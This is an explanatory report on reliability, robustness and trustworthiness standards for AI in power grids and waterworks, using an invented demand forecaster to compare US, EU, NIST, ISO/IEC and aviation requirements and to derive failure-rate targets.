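# Trustworthy and robust AI for critical infrastructure: what reliability standards would require

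## What AI does in critical infrastructure and what reliable, robust and trustworthy mean

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, waterworks, pipelines and railways. These systems depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples include the pressure sensor in a water main, the controller that opens a valve and the screen on which an operator watches the result. A fault in operational technology can black out a city or release untreated sewage, which makes it far more dangerous than a fault in a utility's billing software.

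Utilities have used statistical models and automatic controls for many years. With machine learning, the software learns patterns from past data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, and AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, are newer. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, places predictive models close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business offices. The guidance takes its definition of AI from US law, under which an AI system makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. These three kinds of output are a useful first way to sort the uses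 by risk. One model can produce all three, and the harm from a wrong output depends largely on whether a person reviews it before it affects the equipment.

### Four levels of authority

A system that only forecasts has the least authority. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses machine learning to forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries and the power that large flexible customers will draw. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the forecasts extend two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven models. A separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

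Forecasting errors can still do harm, because people use forecasts to schedule power plants. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, estimates in the trade publication Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast throws off the demand forecast by about 100 megawatts (MW). On a freezing or scorching day, a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

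At the next level, AI gives advice and staff decide what to do about it. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyze drone data so that it can better manage the vegetation on its land, and Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. AI advice is also moving into the control room. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. The safeguard at this level is a person's ability to spot errors. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss whatever the AI misses, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. False alarms also distract operators and can lead them into further mistakes.

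Some AI systems control equipment within limits that people set beforehand. Emerald AI sells software that lowers a data center's power draw when the grid is under strain. The software turns a utility's request into targets for computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The two sides agree on the limits in advance. The utility sets the largest reduction it may request, the minimum notice, the maximum duration and how often it may ask, while the data center sets minimum levels that protect its critical work. Emerald AI's head of product described this design to Utility Dive, but the description is not evidence that the limits hold under stress. At a smaller scale, some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run a pump or a breaker, contain lightweight models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state, according to CISA.

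An AI system has full authority when it can act without a person approving each action and without being limited to a narrow list of permitted actions. A driverless car, for example, steers and brakes through traffic by itself. Grid operators have been far more reluctant to give AI this authority. According to *AI In Grid Operations*, a review by the analyst firm Verdantix, security, regulatory and operational risks still limit AI's use in real-time autonomous control, even as its use in forecasting and planning accelerates. Santee Cooper does plan to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to tell reporters which ones. CISA advises caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

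A utility can give a model more control over its operations without changing the model. For example, if it connects a demand forecast to software that starts power plants automatically, the forecast becomes part of a control system. The forecast is as accurate as before, but there is no longer a person who might question a strange number before the software acts on it. Evidence that was good enough when operators used the forecast as advice may therefore be too weak for automatic control.

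### How far adoption has gone

*AI Breaks Out*, by the consultancy L.E.K., reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* gives a lower figure, "more than two in five", for a group of uses that includes outage management, predictive maintenance and energy demand management. Both firms sell advice or software to utilities. Their percentages do not show how extensively each utility uses AI, since one with a single pilot may count the same as one that relies on AI every day.

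Regulators know little more. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the New York Public Service Commission has ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for managing them. The commission said the extent and scope of AI in New York's utility operations "remains unclear", as quoted by Utility Dive. None of these sources reports how many systems hold each level of authority, which is the more useful number for safety. Participants in a study by Stanford’s Bits & Watts Initiative and several power-industry bodies expect further adoption to depend on trusted data, secure deployment, validation, workforce readiness and regulatory confidence.

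### An invented forecaster

Demand forecasting is a convenient running example because it is so common. The example uses an invented grid with peak demand of 50,000 MW, and all its numbers are invented too. Each day, a machine-learning model forecasts demand for every hour of the next day. Operators then schedule enough power plants to meet the forecast plus 3,000 MW of reserve, which is spare capacity they can call on at short notice.

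The forecaster fails in any hour when demand exceeds the forecast by more than 3,000 MW. That margin is 6% of demand at the 50,000 MW peak and 10% on a mild night with demand of 30,000 MW, so the same percentage error is more dangerous at the peak.

The definition is deliberately one-sided because a forecast that is 4,000 MW too high wastes money on idle plants but leaves nobody without power. Common accuracy scores, such as the average size of the error, treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike. They also average a few very large errors with thousands of small ones, so a model with an excellent score could still fail in the coldest hour of the year. The example assumes that every scheduled plant runs. On a real grid, plants break down in the same cold that drives demand up, so part of the reserve would already be in use.

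### Competing definitions

Reliability, robustness and resilience have no single agreed meaning. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions from a vocabulary by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in engineering, provides another set.

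| Term | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, as NIST quotes or adapts it | Al-Refai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Consistent behavior within the intended conditions, at an acceptable failure rate |
| Robustness | Keeping up the level of performance in a variety of circumstances | Acceptable behavior despite changed data, attacks, missing information or failed tools |
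| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or degrading safely and gracefully | Anticipating, withstanding, recovering from and adapting to disturbances |

Resilience is the least settled of the three terms. Under the adapted ISO/IEC wording, a system is resilient if it keeps working normally through a storm. In the same passage, NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a vendor promising a "resilient" forecaster means that it will stay accurate through an ice storm or that it will recover its accuracy afterward.

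Engineers cannot test for robustness under "a variety of circumstances" until someone lists the circumstances and states how severe each may be. A measure of robustness is more useful if it is expressed in units, such as degrees of cold or megawatts of unexpected demand. The ISO/IEC wording for reliability is closer to something engineers can test, since it includes a time period and a set of conditions.

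It makes sense to define each term so that engineers can measure it. Reliability is how consistently a system meets its stated requirements under stated conditions over a stated time. Robustness is how large a disturbance or change in conditions the system can withstand before it stops meeting those requirements. Resilience is how well the system and its operators recover after it fails to meet them.

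Trustworthiness is wider than any of these. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The first is the base for the rest, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy however open or private it is. Al-Refai and colleagues sort similar material into five dimensions: staying safely within limits, performing dependably even under stress, being open to inspection, leaving a record that shows who or what was responsible, and keeping data private and the system secure. They do not list fairness as a separate dimension, and they give more prominence to the ability to reconstruct what a system did. That suits infrastructure control better than hiring, though fairness still matters when AI helps decide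 which neighborhoods lose power first.

Ratings on the items in either list can't simply be added up to show that a system is trustworthy. NIST treats trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so high accuracy can't make up for poor security. It also expects trade-offs, for instance between accuracy and interpretability, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. NIST is revising the framework and also plans a profile for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) write in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* that this profile should harmonize definitions across the sectors.

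### How the three properties come apart

Suppose engineers trained the hypothetical forecaster on ten winters in which the temperature never fell below −8°C. In two years of service in similar weather, demand never exceeded the forecast by more than 1,900 MW. The forecaster met its requirement in every hour and has been reliable in those conditions.

Then the temperature falls to −18°C one night. Electric heaters run continuously, and heat pumps switch on their backup elements, which draw far more power. The model's training data doesn't include this behavior, so the model extrapolates from milder nights. It forecasts demand of 44,500 MW, but actual demand reaches 49,000 MW. The error of 4,500 MW is one and a half times the reserve.

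The two good years were sound evidence, but only about winters down to −8°C. To measure robustness, the engineers would have needed to test the model on colder and colder nights until the gap passed 3,000 MW. If that happened at −13°C, the model's robustness to cold would extend five degrees below its coldest training night. Resilience would be how quickly the operators noticed the shortfall, found emergency power and rebuilt the reserve.

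Now suppose the vendor retrains the model with data from colder regions, and in tests it stays within the 3,000 MW margin down to −20°C. The new version is robust to cold. But the vendor also updates it every week without notice, keeps no record of the inputs behind each forecast, and takes temperatures from a feed that anyone on the network could alter. After a bad forecast, nobody could tell whether the weather, the latest update or an intruder had caused it, so the utility would lack sufficient grounds for relying on the forecaster, even though it is accurate.

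*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why.

A good record through hard winters is some reason to trust a model, even if nobody can explain how it works. As NIST points out, transparency alone does not make a system accurate. But a track record applies only to one version of a model, fed with one kind of data. Without logs and version numbers, a utility cannot show that it is still running the version that has the record.

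Requiring an AI system to explain its outputs is harder to satisfy than requiring it to keep records. ERCOT says AI adoption in its operations has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret, and it expects techniques that explain individual predictions to help. CISA calls it an open question whether such techniques are adequate for operational technology. NIST distinguishes between what happened, how the system reached its output, and why it did so in terms that are meaningful to the user. Good logs can show what happened using existing tools, so a utility could require them now, before research settles the other two questions.

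### Changed conditions and stated uncertainty

The −18°C night is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Shift can also be gradual. CISA's list of risks of AI in operational technology includes "model drift," in which a model loses accuracy over time as it receives data unlike its training data. Data centers are a likely cause of drift on power grids. Goldman Sachs expects their demand in the United States to reach 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to Utility Dive. A model trained on 2025 data would be forecasting demand on a noticeably different grid in 2027, even if the weather were the same. Some new data centers will also reduce their demand when a utility asks, which weakens the link between temperature and demand.

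An operating domain is the written description of the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work and have tested it. For the invented forecaster, it might specify temperatures from −8°C to 38°C, all weather feeds less than six hours old, and no more than 500 MW of new large customers since the last training. The idea is well established for road vehicles. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard from that field, which calls for defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and switching to a safe fallback. With a written domain, the operators would have known from the weather forecast the evening before that the model's track record no longer applied, though the first version of the forecaster would have been no more accurate at −18°C.

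A forecast can also include a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Instead of forecasting demand of 44,000 MW for 6 p.m., a model might give a 90% interval from 42,500 to 45,800 MW. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. If the model issues 1,000 such intervals and demand falls within 900 of them, coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. If demand falls within only 820, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

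Calibration applies the same idea to probabilities in general. Events that a model gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is necessary, but a model can easily achieve it without being useful. A model that ignored the weather and gave every winter evening the same very wide interval could have perfect coverage over a winter, but it would not help operators decide how many plants to run the next day.

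Even a good 90% interval may not tell a grid operator how likely failure is. Suppose the interval above leaves a 5% chance that demand exceeds its upper end, 45,800 MW. Failure begins at 47,000 MW, the forecast plus the reserve. The operator can conclude only that the chance of failure is at most 5%, or up to 438 hours a year. No utility would accept a bound that loose. To get a tighter one, the model has to estimate the probability of extreme demand, where it has the least data.

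Averages can also hide poor performance in the worst hours. Suppose a model forecasts demand for 1,000 hours, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are severely cold. Demand falls inside the forecast interval in 846 of the ordinary hours, or 94%, but in only 54 of the cold ones. Overall coverage is 90%, so the model looks well calibrated. Yet its intervals miss almost half the time in severe cold, when the reserve is most likely to run out. An engineer would find this only by computing coverage for the cold hours separately.

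## What existing laws and standards require

None of the main US and EU rules for power grids and waterworks sets a maximum failure rate for AI. US rules mostly require grid operators to achieve certain results, whatever tools they use. The EU has a law specific to AI, but it doesn't specify how accurate AI must be, and its requirements for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. The documents that deal most directly with AI in safety equipment are voluntary or still in draft.

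### US standards for grid performance

In 2005 the US Congress made reliability standards mandatory for companies that own or run the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A company that violates a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

Several of these standards set measurable limits on the grid's performance. Under BAL-001, the operator that balances supply and demand in a region may not let the imbalance stay outside a set limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. Under BAL-002, the operator has 15 minutes to restore the balance after suddenly losing a large power plant, and it must plan to hold enough reserve to cover its largest possible single loss. Neither standard specifies how to forecast demand. The operator may use a neural network,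 a spreadsheet or an experienced employee's judgment, and it remains responsible for the result even if a vendor supplied the forecast.

These limits would not rule out the failure in the running example. On the −18°C night, the operators had 47,500 MW available, including the reserve, and demand reached 49,000 MW. If they could not buy the missing 1,500 MW, they would have to cut off customers. Doing so quickly would rebalance supply and demand, so the operators could comply with BAL-001 while hundreds of thousands of homes lost their heating. BAL-002 would not help much either, because the reserve it requires is based on the loss of equipment, not on errors in the demand forecast. If the grid's largest plant produced 1,400 MW, a reserve of 1,400 MW would be enough to comply.

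A third standard, TOP-002, comes closer to addressing forecasting. It requires a plan for the next day that covers expected demand and reserves, and its newer version also requires a written method for setting reserves in extreme cold. The operator chooses the method, and the standard sets no limit on forecast error.

According to Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions*, NERC's 2026 work on data centers treats AI as an electrical load, not as a tool for running the grid, and has separate registrations for owners and operators of "computational load."

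### What federal auditors found

NERC's security rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, mainly prescribe precautions, such as approving and reviewing who has access to a control system, rather than results. FERC staff audit companies against these standards and published the lessons from that year's audits on October 13, 2026.

The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. The tools were "generally controlled," though companies handled the tools' access differently, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. FERC's report calls the tools "super intelligence," a label several US agencies now use for AI in general. Its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*.

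FERC staff judged these tools under three requirements of the standard CIP-004-7, which cover granting access, revoking it and controlling access to sensitive information about grid systems. An auditor can use them to check who allowed an assistant to read a control center's network diagrams. The requirements don't cover whether the assistant interprets the diagrams correctly, so an assistant that gave wrong advice one time in ten could still pass.

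The CIP requirements are binding, but the staff report does not add to them. The previous edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), includes a notice that its contents do not bind the Commission.

Another lesson from 2026 matters more for AI that controls equipment, although FERC staff did not connect it with AI. In two cases, a parent company or a contractor ran power plants for several operators from a single control center. Each operator had put its own systems in the lowest security category, but the center as a whole belonged in the middle one. An AI agent could create the same problem. If a vendor's agent ran batteries for ten operators with 200 MW each, it would control 2,000 MW, which is above the 1,500 MW threshold for putting a center that controls generation in the middle category. The CIP standards therefore contain a threshold that could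 apply to AI, but it is based on how much power a system controls, regardless of how often the system makes mistakes.

### State regulators ask for information first

New York's order requiring utilities to list their AI uses is also binding. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* reports that the order covers 12 electric, gas and water utilities and gave them until November 16, 2026 to file, unless they obtained an extension. For each system, they must describe what it does and how closely people oversee it. In a second filing, they must disclose how they verify and test AI before using it and how staff can override it.

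The order sets no minimum for any of this. A utility could comply by disclosing that it tested its forecaster on ten winters, or on a single mild month. The state commission will compare the disclosures with each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service, which could eventually lead to firmer requirements. A member of the commission's staff called the inventory "step zero." Arizona is at a similar stage, and its utility regulator opened an inquiry in March 2026.

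### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

An AI system is therefore not high-risk merely because a water or power company uses it. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centers. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count.

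In June 2026 the EU approved amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that clarify when a component has a safety function. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only optimizes performance, improves efficiency or automates a service does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper contrasts AI that reduces a factory's energy use, which does not qualify, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown, which does.

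It is unclear whether the invented forecaster is a safety component. Its purpose is to schedule power plants, and a grid cannot run without some forecast of demand, so the preamble suggests that it is not. Yet its failure on a freezing night could endanger people's health by leaving them without heat. DLA Piper discusses the new wording in connection with AI built into products, so the wording's effect on the infrastructure entry in Annex III is uncertain. A utility could reasonably ask its national regulator before assuming that a forecaster is exempt. A model that closes a valve when it detects a pressure surge would much more clearly be a safety component.

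### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in service, its developer must limit the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs.

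The article gives no figure for any of these properties. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

A buyer can check a declared figure, but its usefulness depends on the metric. If the forecaster were high-risk, its vendor could declare an average error of 2% over the year, which would hide how it performed in the coldest hours. It would be far more useful to declare how often demand exceeds the forecast by more than 3,000 MW, with separate results for severe cold. Article 15 does not specifically require this, although a regulator might decide that the average alone did not show an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

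Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, they start on August 2, 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that buys a system in 2026 may therefore need to write equivalent duties into the contract.

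The omnibus makes one part of that contract easier to negotiate. If a utility becomes the legal provider of a system that another company first supplied, the original provider must cooperate. According to DLA Piper, this includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing.

### European standards are still incomplete

The EU expects technical standards to define what "appropriate" means. When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must prove compliance another way.

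One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain these standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) records how far each had come by July 10, 2026:

- Quality management had passed its formal vote, with publication expected during the summer.
- Risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public comment, with deadlines in July and August.
- Bias and data quality were with the European Commission, with public comment expected in September.

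The list has no separate entry for accuracy or robustness, the parts of Article 15 that matter most for a forecaster, though DLA Piper expects standards on both. Until those are published, a developer has no official European method for showing that a grid model is accurate enough. Even after that, a general standard covering AI in hiring, credit and electricity is more likely to specify how to choose and report a metric than to set an error limit in megawatts.

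### What NIST plans

NIST has no power to regulate utilities, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. The framework's planned profile for critical infrastructure is so far only a concept note that Sheh and Stanley wrote in April 2026.

The two-page note names several properties that the profile should address. Engineers could turn these into requirements, but the note sets no numerical thresholds.

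A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input, which makes it easier to test and its mistakes easier to reproduce. However, determinism does little to guarantee reliability. The invented forecaster could return the same figure, 4,500 MW too low, every time engineers reran the −18°C night.

Graceful degradation means performance declines gradually as conditions worsen. The concept note's example is an optimization system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts human supervisors. If one of the forecaster's weather feeds failed, the forecaster might continue with the others and widen its prediction interval. A utility could test this by removing one feed at a time and measuring how much the forecast error grows.

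Fail-safe operation means that a failed system leaves the equipment in a safe state. A gas burner can do this by closing the fuel valve, which puts out the flame. A power grid has no equivalent, because switching it off is itself harmful. For a forecasting system, failing safe would have to mean something like reverting to a simpler forecast and scheduling extra reserve, and the operators would need to decide in advance how much.

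Sheh and Stanley also give examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy. One is a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity," an idea close to the operating domain. Another predicts the stability of a system and comes with "verifiable performance guarantees." A final profile that explained how to write and check such a guarantee would be more useful to a buyer than another list of principles. In the note, Sheh and Stanley also promise practical, measurable steps and help for infrastructure operators in communicating their requirements to developers.

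NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. At the end of September, its main AI page, *Super intelligence*, still listed only the concept note. NIST has issued a preliminary draft of a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

### How functional safety standards classify AI

Functional safety is the engineering of protective systems, such as a controller that stops a pump before the pressure bursts a pipe. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels by how often they may fail. Engineers wrote the standard's software rules for programs that follow a specification, but a neural network may have no complete specification to check it against.

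ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It tries to fill this gap, but as a technical report it offers information and imposes no requirements. It classifies AI by technology and by use.

The technology classes depend on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs:

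- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the needed assurance.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known set of additional methods would close the gap.

A simple formula based on known physics might belong in class I, while a large neural network whose behavior nobody can adequately verify would belong in class III. The class depends partly on which verification methods exist, so it can change as research improves.

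The usage levels describe how the AI could affect the safety function. The examples below, from an imaginary waterworks, show how they differ.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A model stops a pump when it detects dangerous pressure |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model checks the pressure sensor and reports faults to staff |
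| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that then decides automatically | A learning tool sets the pressure at which a conventional controller stops the pump |
| B2 | Helps develop the safety system, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An energy-saving model runs the pipes closer to their pressure limit |
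| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated model plans the maintenance budget |

A grid forecasting system would probably be at level C. It is not a protective device, but a bad forecast makes it more likely that the grid's emergency relays will have to disconnect customers. The classification covers systems that affect safety without being part of the safety equipment, which the AI Act's "safety component" test handles awkwardly. It also lets engineers match their response to how much the system affects safety.

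For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 recommends setting acceptance criteria at three stages: collecting the data, learning from it, and producing outputs in service. For the pump model at level A1, engineers might first check that the data included enough real pressure surges. They would then measure how many surges the trained model missed in separate data, and finally test whether it stopped the pump in time when a sensor was faulty. TR 5469 does not set the pass marks for these checks, which depend on each application's safety requirements.

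It also warns that continued learning from observations can make a model overemphasize common data and overlook "extreme, but critical, conditions," a risk that is relevant to infrastructure. Continued learning also moves the model away from the version engineers tested.

A more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. It keeps the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* and divides the subject into several parts. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body. As a technical specification, it will rank above a technical report but below a full international standard, and companies will have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

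### How aviation combines a target with AI-specific evidence

For large airliners, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects any catastrophic failure to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. This target applies regardless of the technology used, including hydraulics, ordinary software and machine learning.

EASA's 2024 concept paper adds guidance on the evidence that machine learning needs. It introduces "learning assurance" because engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network as they can to lines of code. An applicant describes the operating domain, shows that the training data represent it and provides evidence that the model will perform as well on unseen data. The guidance also distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works in a team with one, and calls for more evidence as the AI gains authority. It does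 not yet cover the most autonomous systems.

For the grid, NERC sets numerical limits on results, but it has no AI-specific guidance on how to show in advance that a model will help an operator meet them. Aviation's approach is also hard to copy because EASA approves an aircraft design before passengers board, whereas US grid operators can generally start using a new demand forecaster without NERC's approval.

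### Which documents set a threshold

| Document | Legal force | Performance threshold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NERC operating standards | Binding | None for AI; numerical limits on grid performance |
| NERC CIP standards | Binding | None; security precautions |
| New York's 2026 order | Binding on 12 utilities | None; disclosure only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, with infrastructure duties from December 2, 2027 | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no figure |
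| NIST AI framework | Voluntary | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary | None |
| NIST infrastructure profile | Concept note | None proposed |
| European AI standards | Voluntary; most in draft in July 2026 | None yet available for accuracy or robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | None in its stated scope |

### Whether AI needs its own standard

There is a good case for leaving AI to the existing rules about results. Customers care whether the power stays on, and a forecast that is 4,500 MW too low does the same damage whether it comes from a neural network or a spreadsheet. A rule for AI alone would need a definition of AI, and vendors would have a reason to design or describe their products to fall outside it. Such a rule could also delay replacing a poor conventional method with a better learned one. Rules about results let operators switch as soon as the evidence is good enough,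 and keep responsibility with the company that knows the grid best.

The 2026 audits give this position some support. FERC staff applied requirements that were not specific to AI and found AI tools generally under control. But they were checking access, which is much easier to audit than the quality of an AI system's advice.

The main weakness of rules about results is that they reveal rare failures too late. The forecaster ran for two years without a failure before the −18°C night, so a review of its results before then would have found nothing wrong. Conventional equipment can fail in rare conditions too, but engineers can often calculate from physics how a cable or transformer will behave in extreme cold. They have no equally dependable calculation for a neural network trained only on milder nights.

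Rules that apply to each operator separately can also miss shared failures. If five neighboring grid operators bought the same forecasting model, all five could have good records and still run short of power in the same cold hour, when each was counting on imports from the others.

In the column *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) argues for a separate definition of "reliable AI," warning that without one, utilities risk bringing random behavior into systems engineers designed to be predictable. Knuckey proposes requiring AI to give the same answer to the same question, draw on structured technical knowledge, be able to say "I don't know," and keep a record that operators can trace. In one demonstration, an AI system refused to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment, because the circuit breaker had to be opened first, a rule it had taken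 from the utility's written procedures.

The column relies heavily on interviews with executives at companies that sell such systems, and one successful refusal does not show how often the system would catch a dangerous command. Its examples of error also come mostly from language models, whose problems differ from those of demand-forecasting models. Still, a warning that the model was unsure would have helped on the −18°C night, and no NERC limit on results requires one.

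Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's update can change how a model behaves without altering any of the settings that NERC's configuration rules require a utility to track.

Banking offers a precedent for adding AI-specific supervision to existing rules. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the US, has written a framework for examiners that extends its existing approach to model risk. It has sections on permitted uses, human control, testing and monitoring, and includes illustrative risk tiers. The framework is not evidence that such guidance prevents failures.

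The disagreement is partly about what reliability target a system should meet and partly about what evidence should show that it meets it. There are strong cases for both a technology-neutral target and AI-specific evidence. There is no good reason to tolerate more frequent blackouts from a spreadsheet than from a neural network, but a learned model's good record in ordinary weather reveals little about how it will behave in extreme weather. AI-specific evidence is most needed where AI controls equipment automatically, with no operator to question a strange number.

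## Setting a failure-rate target and calculating the testing it needs

There is no set limit on how often AI in infrastructure may fail, so a utility or its supplier has to work one out. Engineers usually start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to a target for the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a computer's target comes from an analysis of the larger system it belongs to, including how often a computer failure would lead to an accident.

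### From a hazard to a number

The waterworks model stops a pump when it detects pressure that could burst a main. Suppose the utility will accept one burst from this cause in 2,000 years. Dangerous surges happen about once every two years, so there would be about 1,000 in that time. A mechanical relief valve handles 98% of them. In the other 20, only the model can prevent a burst, and it can miss only one. Its target is therefore a failure probability of 1 in 20, or 5%, each time it is needed.

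The model's target depends heavily on how reliable the valve is. If the valve actually handles only 90% of surges, the model must deal with the other 100, and its target tightens to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the valve and the model fail independently. A surge violent enough to jam the valve may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. In that case, both protections would fail together, and bursts would be more frequent than the utility planned.

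The harmful outcome for the hypothetical demand forecaster is a day on which operators have to cut off customers because the scheduled plants cannot meet demand. Suppose the grid's planners accept one such day in ten years from all causes, including plant breakdowns and damaged power lines. They allot a fifth of this to forecast errors, which comes to one day in 50 years. After a failed forecast, operators can sometimes avoid cutting off customers by buying emergency power from neighboring grids or paying factories to shut down. If these measures work four times in five, the forecaster may fail on five days in 50 years, or one day in ten years.

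This calculation is also less reliable in severe cold, because neighboring grids are short of power in the same weather and emergency measures might work only one time in five. If most forecast failures happen in severe cold, giving customers the same protection would require the forecaster to fail no more than about once in 40 years.

### Safety integrity levels and "one day in ten years"

The pump model's target is a probability per surge, while the forecaster's is a rate over time. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction. It sets a probability of failure on demand for protective functions that have to act no more than once a year. It sets a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or control equipment continuously. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one failure in 100,000 hours on average.

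| Safety integrity level | Failure probability on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are closer than they look, since a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A device that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten will fail about once in ten years. A controller with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour will fail about once in 11 years.

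The pump model's 5% falls within SIL 1, the least demanding band. Meeting that figure would not be enough to earn SIL 1, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the software, and these get stricter at each higher level.

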